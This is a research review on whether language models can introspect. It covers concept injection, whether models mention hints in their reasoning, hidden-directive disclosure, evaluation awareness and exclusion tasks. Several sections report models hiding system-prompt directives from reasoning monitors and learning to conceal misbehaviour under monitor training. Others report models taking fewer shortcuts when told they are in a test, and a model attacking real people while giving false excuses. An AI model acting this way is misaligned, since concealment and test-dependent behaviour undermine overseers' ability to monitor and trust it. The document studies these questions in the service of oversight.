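Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how an injection changes the answer in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They used transcoders, which approximate part of each layer with a large set of more interpretable units called features. Gate features, in later layers, promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. Evidence carriers, another group of features mostly in the layers just after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. Each of the hundreds of thousands of carriers has a small effect, but the model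 can answer yes when together they suppress the gates enough.

To test this account, the researchers returned the top gate features to the values they have without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the model's reply had to begin by saying it detected a thought, the same intervention reduced how often it named the right concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so much of the information about the concept remained available while the model was answering no. Removing the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

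The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought on 42.3% of control trials and on 39.5% to 41.7% of injected ones, which gives a d′ of about zero. Its main gate also responded much more weakly to injections. These results do not support the idea that the base model could report injections freely until post-training taught it to say no. Lindsey had likewise found that base versions of Claude produced many false alarms and showed no net ability to detect injections.

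The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B released a version from each stage of training, so researchers can see when the ability appears. After instruction tuning, the model still could not tell injected trials from control trials. It could after the direct preference optimisation stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. When Macar and colleagues ran this training themselves, preference pairs from any one domain, such as code, science or multilingual text, gave the model some ability to tell the trials apart. Post-training therefore created both the model's default "no" and its ability to answer otherwise.

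### Did removing refusals raise sensitivity?

The researchers suspected that training models to refuse harmful requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts. To test this, they found the direction in Gemma's hidden states that separates harmful from harmless instructions and removed it, a procedure called refusal ablation. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

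After the ablation, d′ was 1.8 and c was 0.55. The values before it depend on how one corrects the false-alarm rate of zero, and the log-linear correction depends on the number of control trials:

| Control trials | Corrected false-alarm rate | d′ before | c before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.050% | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.0050% | 2.7 | 2.6 |

The ablation would seem to have raised sensitivity if there were 100 control trials, lowered it if there were 1,000, and left it unchanged if there were about 430. The criterion fell in every case, and that change alone could account for the whole result. If d′ had been 1.8 throughout, a hit rate of 10.8% would have come with about one false alarm per 860 control trials, so a few hundred trials would usually contain none.

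Macar and colleagues often summarise performance as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, but this difference also depends on the criterion. For an observer with a constant d′ of 1.8, the difference is 11 percentage points at a hit rate of 10.8% and 57 points at a hit rate of 63.8%, so an increase of that size is not evidence of better sensitivity.

The assumption of equal spreads is doubtful here too. At a higher injection strength, Gemma detected 55 of 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 of them, so the evidence must vary far more across injected trials than across control trials. It would be better to record the YES/NO margin on each trial and compare its AUC before and after the ablation.

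Even the false-alarm rate of zero holds only for some prompts. The researchers numbered their trials from 1 to 10 because some higher numbers produced false reports. "Trial 30", for example, reliably led Gemma to claim that it detected a thought about apples.

The result of a second experiment is harder to explain by a change in the criterion. The researchers used 8,000 labelled examples of correct answers to train a single vector, which they added to the model on every trial. On 100 concepts left out of the training, detection rose by 74.7 points with no false alarms. Many injections that the model had denied must therefore have left evidence it could use to report them correctly. But the training also taught the model which answer was right on each kind of trial, which the original prompt did not do.

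### A general push towards yes

A high d′ in these experiments shows that the injection affects the answer, but the added vector might simply make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Detecting the Disturbance*. After they corrected for the model's usual preference for NO, it appeared to detect the strongest injections at the first layer with 97.3% accuracy. But these injections raised the YES/NO margin by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes had a correlation of 0.999. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also treats the yes/no question as unreliable in this model, for the same reason.

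Lindsey asked Claude 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and injections did not make it say yes more often. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injections changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers. These controls are weaker than they look, because a probability near zero barely rises even when the margin changes a lot. The change of 4.4 that had such a large effect on the detection question would raise the probability of "yes" on another question from one in 100,000 to only about one in 1,200. On questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" rose by up to 25.8 percentage points, and under several prompts it rose more than on the detection question. Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors had almost no effect on the detection question, so any push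 toward "yes" depends on the vector's direction. Comparing margins, as Hahami and colleagues did, is more informative.

A forced-choice test avoids the problem of an injection pushing the model towards YES, because YES is not among the answers. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama ten sentences, injected a vector into one of them and asked which one it was. Llama chose the right sentence up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. When two sentences received injections of different strengths, it picked the stronger one up to 83% of the time, against 50% by chance. The researchers averaged over positions so that a preference for a particular number could not produce these scores.

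The same small model's yes/no answers therefore revealed nothing specific about the injection, while its forced-choice answers located it well. Both abilities were limited to injections in early layers and disappeared by about layer 10 of 32. A vector added that early comes before nearly all of the model's processing, so it may act much like a change to the words themselves. The forced-choice prompt also told the model that one sentence contained an injected thought, so the model could locate it without volunteering that anything had happened.

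### Detection without identification

Lederman and Mahowald ran nearly 88,000 injection trials with 821 concepts on two open models. They sorted the "yes" replies by whether the model named the right concept, named a wrong one or stayed vague. They argue that detection is content-agnostic, meaning the models can register that something is wrong without reliable access to what it is. The models often guessed a common word instead. In Claude, too, the words given in false alarms or after meaningless vectors were injected followed no clear pattern, although some models favoured "apple".

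A model that cannot identify the injected concept can withhold only the fact that something changed when it answers "no". Correct naming is also weak evidence of introspection, because the injected vector directly raises the probability of related words. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reduced this problem by asking the model for the concept's number in a freshly shuffled list of nine. In late layers, the number carried up to 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of the 3.17 bits that perfect identification would give. At that setting, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

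The researchers accept that this shows only that the concept's influence persisted, since the information was greatest under a prompt where detection was at chance. Across prompts, identification correlated with detection in Qwen-32B (0.68), but not significantly in either of the two larger models they tested. Macar and colleagues' intervention on the gates reduced detection much more than identification, which suggests that the two rely on largely separate mechanisms.

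### Altered activations or an unusual input?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two requirements for claims that a model monitors its own states. The model's report must depend on something that cannot be recovered from the input, and the model must represent its state as a state.

Experiments modelled on biofeedback fail the first requirement. Ji-An and colleagues showed a model short descriptions of people's actions with labels calculated from its own hidden states, and the model learned to predict the labels of new descriptions. In one version, the labels came from the main direction in which the hidden states varied. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier using only the vectors entering the first layer, and it did as well as the model or better. In another version, the labels came from a probe for moral wrongness. When the researchers retrained the probe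 on shuffled labels, so that its direction in the hidden states had no link to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always giving the more common label. The model could succeed by reading the descriptions, much as Nisbett and Wilson found that outside observers could match people's accounts of their own behaviour.

Concept injection meets the first requirement because the text does not change. But in Lindsey's design, "my activations were altered" and "something here is unusual" are true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but they did not alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some hits and few false alarms on the original task, but both often classified the new trials as injected thoughts.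 When they added a third option for a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". The models' reports are therefore compatible with a general sensitivity to irregularity.

The September 2026 circuit study, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, replies that detecting an anomaly can be introspective if the report meets Lindsey's four conditions. It tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by showing them ten labelled words, injecting a vector at one word or at none, and asking them to name the position or answer "none". The models named the right position on 44% to 66% of trials with an injection and answered "none" on 63% to 89% of trials without one.

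Two controls addressed the anomaly objection. Random vectors of the same size did not make the models report a position more often than they did with no injection. Replacing a word in the text, without an injection, led the models to name its position on only 1% to 11% of trials. The paper concludes that the models respond to what is injected rather than to any large disturbance.

The comparison with random vectors was not quite fair, because the researchers had searched the models' English vocabulary for the 300 concepts that gave the most accurate reports but had not selected the random vectors. The other control is weak because a new word hardly stands out in a list of ten unrelated ones. The models also had no way to say that the text, rather than their activations, had changed. The study shows that the models' reports are selective, but not that the models could pass the three-way test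 of Singh and colleagues.

Its account of the circuit is more directly relevant to denial. Thirty-two attention heads, the transformer components that move information between tokens, influence whether the model reports a position at all. These are the gate heads. One or two router heads in a later layer help select the position. The researchers replaced the router heads' outputs with those from an injected run and the gate heads' outputs with those from a control run. The models then answered "none" much more often than they normally did after an injection, even though the router heads contained the position information.

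Singh and colleagues would still want evidence that any of this involves the model representing its own state, because a program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state grew too large would also detect injections. They would be more persuaded by a feature that responded to several kinds of abnormal processing and that the model also used for other purposes, such as deciding when to hedge. But there can be a gap between detection and report without such a representation. Even if the model detects only that something is unusual, it can leave this out of its report by answering "no" to the vague question of whether a concept seems salient.

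### Does a trained "no" count as withholding?

Three parts of the case that models withhold what they detect have some support. Late hidden states contain information about the injection, changing the gates alters the answer, and suitable prompts produce correct reports that the default prompt does not. It is still unclear why models answer no by default.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the late loss of the signal, none of which they tested. Post-training may have penalised claims to unusual abilities, pretraining text may contain few such claims by AI systems, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model answers "no" by default. Macar and colleagues have evidence for the first. They trained five models on about 1,000 pairs of replies in which the preferred reply affirmed having some equivalent of inner states and the rejected one denied it. At a moderate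 injection strength, detection improved in all five models and false alarms stayed near zero. Training instead on emotional language greatly increased false alarms, and training on hedged language had no effect. A learned habit of denying inner states therefore seems to suppress some correct reports.

This habit is better described as an overgeneral default than as withholding. A trained policy does keep available information out of the answer, but withholding, as defined here, requires training directed at that information, and no developer is known to have rewarded models for denying injected concepts. The gates favour "no" unless there is enough evidence against it, as a strict criterion does, and general preference data were enough to produce the ability to discriminate. Training a model to deny inner states comes closer to withholding because it targets a whole class of reports, but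 the resulting policy seems to be to deny such states whether or not the model has any evidence of them. A model that developers had trained to answer "no" specifically when it detected an injection would count as withholding.

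## When a cue changes a model's answer, does the model mention it?

Concept injection changes a model's activations without changing the text. Researchers can also change the text itself by adding a cue to a question. They first compare answers with and without the cue to show that it changes the model's behaviour. They then check whether the model mentions the cue when explaining its answer, either unprompted or in reply to a direct question. The model can usually detect the cue, so the test is whether it reports the cue's influence.

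### People's reasons and observers' guesses

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected many such experiments on people and added their own. In one from 1931, Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. Few thought of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it. When Maier casually set a cord in motion, people typically found this solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had first seen a useless cue, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them said the useless cue had helped and the real one had not, which suggests that the correct reports may have been good guesses.

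In one of their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The passers-by chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later named the first detergent that came to mind. On average, the relevant pairs raised the frequency of target answers such as "Tide" from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason, although nearly all could still recall them. When asked directly whether the pairs had affected them, about a third said they probably had. The researchers divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced. The result ranged from 0% for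 some target words to 244% for others, so for some words far more students reported an influence than were estimated to have been influenced.

Direct questions also produce false reports of influence. A power saw running outside the room had no detectable effect on people's ratings of a film, but 55% of those who heard it said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

The most important control came from an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in which women read a long job application from a would-be counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during her interview. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. A separate group of observers read only a brief description of each detail and said how it would affect such ratings.

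| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were judging which causes seemed plausible. Good grades are a plausible reason to think someone intelligent, so the reports were right in that case without any introspection. Nisbett and Wilson proposed counting people as aware of a cause only if their reports are more accurate than those of observers given a general description of the situation.

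The data behind this table are weaker than the observer control. Each correlation compares averages for only five details, so a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.86 to 0.90. Averages can also hide accurate reports. If the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less, and every reader reported this correctly, the average effect and the average report would both be near zero. Critics made related objections to the statistics, and a reanalysis of this experiment found evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasons.

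### Hints in a model's prompt

The word-pair study could not identify which students the cue had influenced, because some would have said "Tide" anyway. With a language model, researchers can ask the same question with and without the cue and see which answers change.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by adding cues that pointed to one option in a multiple-choice question. For instance, they made "A" the right answer in every worked example, or said that the user favoured one option. The models wrote out their reasoning (a "chain of thought") before answering. Cues towards wrong answers lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, but they almost never appeared in the reasoning, which usually gave other grounds for the wrong answer.

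Developers later trained reasoning models, which write much longer chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave these models six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. They selected cases where the model chose the hinted option only when the hint was present. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Both models date from early 2025, and current models may have different rates.

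Some answers change by chance, which makes the rate of mention look too low. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, and its original answer is never the hinted one. With the hint, 300 answers move to the hinted option and 40 move to the other two. Chance alone seems to move about 20 answers to any one option, so the hint probably caused about 280 of the 300 changes. If the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 84 of the 300, the corrected rate would be 84/280, or 30%, assuming none of the chance changes came with a mention.

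A high rate of mention would not show that the model can tell when a hint affects it, because a model that acknowledged every hint would score 100% even if most hints made no difference. To test for this, researchers would also need to count how often the model claims to have relied on hints that did not change its answer, just as the film study counted false reports about the power saw.

### What counts as a mention

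The score also depends on what the researcher looks for. In *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026) gave eight reasoning models system prompts containing a hidden directive. Some directives were harmless, such as using metric units, and others harmful, such as promoting a fictional investment product. Every prompt also banned phrases like "based on my instructions" and gave an example of reasoning that reached the desired conclusion by other means.

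One measure searched the reasoning for 25 word patterns referring to the instructions or the ban. Checked against labels from two blinded readings, it made no false identifications but found only 72% of the disclosures. For the other measure, a second language model read the reasoning without the prompt and guessed the directive behind it. When the directive was harmful and the word search found nothing, the second model identified the directive's specific target 82% of the time. In runs with no directive, its guess matched such a target only 12% of the time.

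The two measures therefore count different things. A model's reasoning may make the content of an instruction obvious without ever referring to it. In a hint experiment, a model could leave out the professor's opinion but argue in such an unusually one-sided way that a reader guesses something had favoured option C. The reader would then have detected the influence even though the model had not reported it.

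Even this second kind of detection has limits. In four of the eight models, the monitor did no better than chance at separating runs with a harmless directive from runs without one. Harmful directives were easier to detect in all eight models, apparently because they conflicted with the expert role in the prompt. When Shi and colleagues varied harm and conflict separately and analysed them together, only conflict predicted exposure.

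*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, scores monitors by multiplying their true positive and true negative rates. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, though it would get a perfect score on hits alone. But the product still depends on the criterion. With a d′ of 1.8, the product is 0.67 at a neutral criterion and 0.27 at a strict one that gives 27% hits and 0.8% false alarms.

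### Omission, lack of access or concealment

A model may not mention a hint that influenced its answer for at least three reasons. The task may not call for mentioning the hint, although the model could report the influence if asked. The model may lack access to the influence, because the hint made an answer more likely through processing that the written explanation cannot draw on. Or the model may conceal the influence, which is the only case that counts as withholding.

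The same uncertainty affects studies of people. Nisbett and Wilson accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

Asking a model directly whether a hint changed its answer can help identify omissions, but a "yes" is weak evidence that the model has access to what caused the answer. The hint is visible in the prompt, so the model can infer that it probably mattered, as an outside observer would. A good test would ask about hints that did and did not change the answer, and put the same questions to a second model that sees only the prompt and the answer. To meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the first model would have to do better than the second.

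To show that a model is concealing something, researchers have to change the supposed cause of the concealment. Shi and colleagues' ban was an explicit instruction to leave something out, so a model that followed it was withholding in at least a limited sense. Training can have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues recount Baker and colleagues' finding that models can learn to misbehave without showing it in what they write when developers use a monitor of the reasoning as a training signal. A low rate of mention in an ordinary hint experiment has no such known cause.

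A model's failure to mention a cue is also becoming harder to interpret. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute concluded from pre-release tests that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this without being told to.

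The institute also tested how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong mathematics competitor about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models had solved this way would take about six minutes. The more a model can work out without writing, the less its written reasoning has to contain, so a model could leave out a hint it used without having a policy of concealing it.

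### Reports of trained behaviour

The cue can also be a model's training, which may give it a tendency no one has described to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, report that Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code. When asked about themselves, the models could describe the behaviour, with statements such as "The code I write is insecure".

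This shows that training on examples can produce a correct self-description, but the description may not come from introspection. Song and colleagues point out that pretraining text may already link insecure code with descriptions of dangerous code. Training a model to write insecure code might then also make it more likely to produce those descriptions. An observer control would test whether a different model, shown samples of the code, could describe the model that wrote it equally well.

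Training can also change behaviour while reducing reports of it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned by imitating recipes in which a program had replaced the five ingredients. Another learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded leaving them out. Neither kind of training included a stated rule. Agarwal rewarded a third version for avoiding the ingredients when asked what it would use, and for including them when asked what a chef would use. Agarwal then tested the models on 100 new dishes.

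| Measure | Untrained | Imitation | Simple reward | Two-part reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own ingredient lists with none of the five | 4% | 90% | 92% | 3% |
| Chef's lists with at least one of the five | 93% | 36% | 14% | 91% |
| Number of the five named as avoided | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.76 |

The first two kinds of training made the models avoid the ingredients but also made them less likely to name the ingredients as things they avoided. The second row suggests Agarwal's explanation, that the models had become less likely to write the names of the ingredients in any context, including descriptions of what other cooks would do. This is simpler than concluding that the models followed a rule they could not report. A model has to write "garlic" to report that it avoids garlic, so the test of reporting relied on words that training had suppressed, and it therefore fails the sensitivity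 criterion of Shanks and St. John.

The reporting score is also a doubtful measure of self-knowledge. The untrained model had no rule to avoid ingredients, yet it named an average of 0.48 as avoided. The model trained with the two-part reward scored highest, although it almost always used the ingredients. These reports are false alarms, and the drop from 0.48 to 0.07 may mostly reflect that models were less likely to name ingredients.

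Agarwal argues that the trained models still had some access to the constraint. When a model was asked to list the ingredients it would personally use, its lists predicted with 87.8% accuracy which of the five ingredients it would leave out of its recipe. Predicting from how often it left out each ingredient was 77.4% accurate, and the best probe was 83.8% accurate. But listing ingredients is almost the same task as writing the recipe, so the same suppression of words could cause the omissions in both. The probe may only have identified the cuisine, since a Scandinavian salmon dish would contain no soy sauce anyway.

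Adding 20 examples in which the model described its own rule did not raise the score of 0.16. But 900 recipes had trained the opposite habit, so this result may not mean that the model was unable to report the rule. A yes/no question about each ingredient would be a fairer test, because the model would not have to write the names. The study also covers only one small model and five ingredients.

### When a trained preference becomes reportable

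Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used preferences that a model could not guess from common sense. They invented 100 characters and gave each one random preferences about a type of object. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might weigh the noise and price of washing machines in an unusual way. The value of an object x was

U(x) = Σ p<sub>i</sub> × (x<sub>i</sub> − min<sub>i</sub>) / (max<sub>i</sub> − min<sub>i</sub>),

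where x<sub>i</sub> is the object's score on one of five attributes, min<sub>i</sub> and max<sub>i</sub> are the ends of that attribute's range, and p<sub>i</sub> is the character's preference. The researchers trained models to choose the object with the higher value but never showed them the weights. In a separate conversation, they asked for the weights as numbers.

They measured two correlations. Decision performance compares the true weights with those implied by the model's choices, and faithfulness compares the weights implied by its choices with those it reports. For one version of Qwen3-32B, the results were:

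| Training steps | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At 1,000 steps, the model used the preferences to choose but could barely report them. By 3,000 steps its reports were accurate, although it had not been trained to report. The weights were random, so an observer who knew only the character and the attributes could not have guessed them, which makes this much better evidence than a correct description of insecure code. The control is still needed because, before any of this training, all but the smallest models already gave reports that matched their choices better than chance, presumably because both relied on common sense about what people want.

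The researchers found that the delay likely came from where the model stored the preferences. When they removed the changes that training had made, layer by layer, the later version responded five or six layers earlier than the first. They then trained new models on single characters, building on each version. Reporting depended most on layer 38 of 64 in both the faithful and unfaithful models. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the faithful models, but on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. A preference that enters the computation at layer 49 may come too late to affect the processing that produces reports.

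An experiment with Qwen3-14B supports this explanation. The model's reports were poor when the researchers trained all 40 layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, which forced the preferences into earlier layers.

At 1,000 steps, lack of access is a better explanation than concealment. The information affected the model's choices, but no instruction or reward discouraged reporting it. Smaller Qwen3 models made good choices but did not learn to report accurately, and the reports of the 4B and 8B models became negatively correlated with their choices. Gemma-4 31B learned to report well without the long delay.

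### Comparing a model with its near-copies

Nisbett and Wilson's observers were other people with similar beliefs about causes. The closest equivalent for a language model is another model with nearly the same training. Song and colleagues made this comparison with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of the same model that differed only in their random starting values.

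They measured each model's preference between two sentences, one grammatical and one not, in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log-probabilities that the model gave the sentences:

ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

The other measure, ΔMeta, came from prompts such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" It was the difference in log-probability between the two possible answers, averaged over both orders of the sentences in prompts that showed them together. If model A has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model B:

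r(ΔMeta<sub>A</sub>, ΔDirect<sub>A</sub>) > r(ΔMeta<sub>A</sub>, ΔDirect<sub>B</sub>).

Comparing A with a very different model would not be enough. A person's opinions predict a twin's behaviour better than a stranger's opinions do, even if the person has no insight into the twin's mind.

On the 294 sentence pairs where the models disagreed, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted the probabilities of a version with different random starting values. The answers carried some information about the probabilities, since more similar models predicted each other better. But once the researchers accounted for similarity, models predicted themselves no better than they predicted other models. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word in encyclopedia text, news, nonsense sentences and random sequences of words, gave the same result.

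This complicates a result by Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict features of their own replies, such as the second character. Those models predicted themselves better than other models trained on the same facts did. Song and colleagues object that the other models may have been too different from the ones they were predicting. But the models Song and colleagues tested had no training in self-prediction, so the two results are compatible.

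The lack of a self-advantage is also less surprising than it may sound, because the prompts asked which sentence was better English, and a model could answer that well without using its own probabilities. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The study shows that such answers are a poor substitute for measuring probabilities, but it is weaker evidence about what models could report if asked about themselves.

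The control is essential in hint experiments because an observer can see everything that matters, unlike in concept injection, where the text contains no evidence the observer could use.

### Spoken and unspoken recognition of tests

A model may also respond to signs that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It might write unprompted that a scenario looks artificial, do so only when asked, or show this only in its internal states. These require separate measurements, which can give different results.

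When researchers ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test, its answer is a judgement about the text that anyone can make. Needham and colleagues (2025) had models classify transcripts as coming from tests or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, while people reached 0.92. Models could therefore recognise many tests, but this was not evidence of privileged access, since people did better.

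Developers also check whether a model recognizes a test without writing that down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2's system card, the document that reports the model's safety tests. An investigator with tools for reading internal states examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

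These percentages are not rates of concealment, because the definition does not require the model to have stayed silent. They also do not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. cheema criticises the system card for giving little or no estimate of that effect.

It is also uncertain what the internal readings describe. One method, the natural language autoencoder, uses a copy of the model to turn an activation into an English description and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does.

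The method's developers had checked its readings of evaluation awareness by comparing tests with real use, making prompts more realistic, and steering the model towards and away from awareness. The readings changed as expected each time. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but a state that registered artificial wording or a benchmark's format would have changed in the same way, so the evidence does not establish that the model believes it is being tested. Singh and colleagues similarly objected that a model under concept injection might detect only that something is unusual.

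A change in behaviour is better evidence that the model uses such information. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to take an illegitimate shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result tentative, and it comes from one task. Because the line told the models they were in a test, the experiment measured how they responded to that information, not whether they could recognise a test unaided.

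A model's unprompted statements can contradict its answers to direct questions. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often wrote, without being asked, that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons. Yet it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

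The model may have known the targets were real and written a convenient excuse, or the direct question may have prompted a judgement it had not made while attacking, just as a shopper who had never considered position had to consider it once the interviewer brought it up. The conflicting statements show that the model could reach the right conclusion when asked. To show that it had already reached that conclusion when it attacked, researchers would need to find the judgement in its hidden states at that point and test whether changing it altered what the model wrote.

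## Can exclusion tasks separate knowledge a model controls from knowledge it does not?

A person or a model that fails to mention an influence may still be able to resist it. An exclusion task tests this by asking for any answer except one the person has seen or learned. If people give the forbidden answer more often than they would have without seeing it, the information is affecting them and they are failing to keep it out of their answers. This matters for withholding because a model can withhold only what it can leave out of its answers.

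### Words that people could not keep out

In *Unconscious Perception*, Debner and Jacoby (1994) flashed a five-letter word between two other words, then showed people three letters to complete as a word. In an example from *Parallels between Perception without Attention and Perception without Awareness* (Merikle and Joordens, 1997), "spice" is followed by "spi" and two blanks. Exclusion instructions told people to avoid any word that had just appeared, and inclusion instructions told them to use one if it fitted. Under either instruction, people who had seen no suitable word gave the first one that came to mind. For a baseline, the researchers flashed words that did not fit the letters and counted how often people still produced the target word.

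| Flashed word shown for | Target given under inclusion | Target given under exclusion | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 63% | 50% | 34% |
| 500 milliseconds | 96% | 10% | 34% |

The 50% rate for briefly shown words is the important result, because people who consciously saw a word would have avoided it, pushing the rate below 34%. The rise above 34% therefore has to come from an influence they did not control. Most indirect tests cannot separate conscious from unconscious knowledge this way, because both usually push the response in the same direction.

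The 10% for words shown longer shows that people understood the instruction and could follow it. In a second experiment, Debner and Jacoby discarded the data from four of the 36 participants because they often gave the forbidden word even when they had time to see it and nothing to distract them. Without an easy condition like this, a researcher might conclude that people lacked control when they had ignored the instructions.

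Distraction had much the same effect as a brief display. In another of Debner and Jacoby's experiments, cited by Merikle and Joordens, people either ignored two digits beside the flashed word or added them. Those who ignored the digits gave the forbidden word less often than the baseline, while those who added them gave it more often.

Researchers dispute whether exclusion failure shows a lack of awareness. In *Exclusion Failure Does Not Demonstrate Unconscious Perception*, Fisk and Haase (2007) repeated an experiment by Merikle, Joordens and Stolz. They confirmed that people often gave masked words they were supposed to avoid, but did not find the expected success at avoiding words shown for longer. In further experiments, people made these errors even though they could discriminate the target significantly better than chance. *Evidence of weak conscious experiences in the exclusion task*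 likewise suggests that people may see the word consciously but weakly.

The criterion problem arises here too. Someone who thinks of "spice" has to decide whether it was the word on the screen, and a faint impression may not be enough to reject it. Failing to reject the word still shows that the person did not control its influence in that task, and this narrower conclusion is the useful one for language models.

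### Estimating control

An exclusion rate by itself underestimates the uncontrolled influence, because people successfully exclude some of the words. Jacoby's process dissociation procedure corrects for this by combining the two conditions. Let C be the probability that a person can use the knowledge as instructed, and A the probability that the answer comes out anyway when control fails. Under inclusion, people give the target if they have control, or if control fails and the automatic influence produces it. Under exclusion, they give it only in the latter case. The inclusion rate I and exclusion rate E are therefore

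I = C + A(1 − C)

E = A(1 − C).

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives C, and dividing E by the probability that control fails gives A:

C = I − E

A = E/(1 − C).

If people give the target on 70% of inclusion trials and 30% of exclusion trials, C is 0.40 and A is 0.30/0.60, or 0.50. A includes the baseline, so a researcher has to subtract it to isolate the influence of the flashed word. For words shown for 50 milliseconds, Debner and Jacoby estimated a C of 0.10 and an A of 0.58. Subtracting the baseline of 0.34 from A leaves 0.24.

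These estimates leave out six of the 20 people in the experiment, who followed both instructions perfectly for the longer words. Their C was 1, so their A was zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The procedure cannot measure an automatic influence in anyone who has complete control, nor could it in a model that always followed the instructions.

The equations also assume that C and A are the same under both instructions. Suppose A is 0.50 under both, but C is 0.40 under inclusion and falls to 0.20 under exclusion. I stays at 0.70, while E rises to 0.50 × 0.80, or 0.40. The procedure then estimates C as 0.30, which is wrong for both conditions, and A as 0.57, although its true value is still 0.50.

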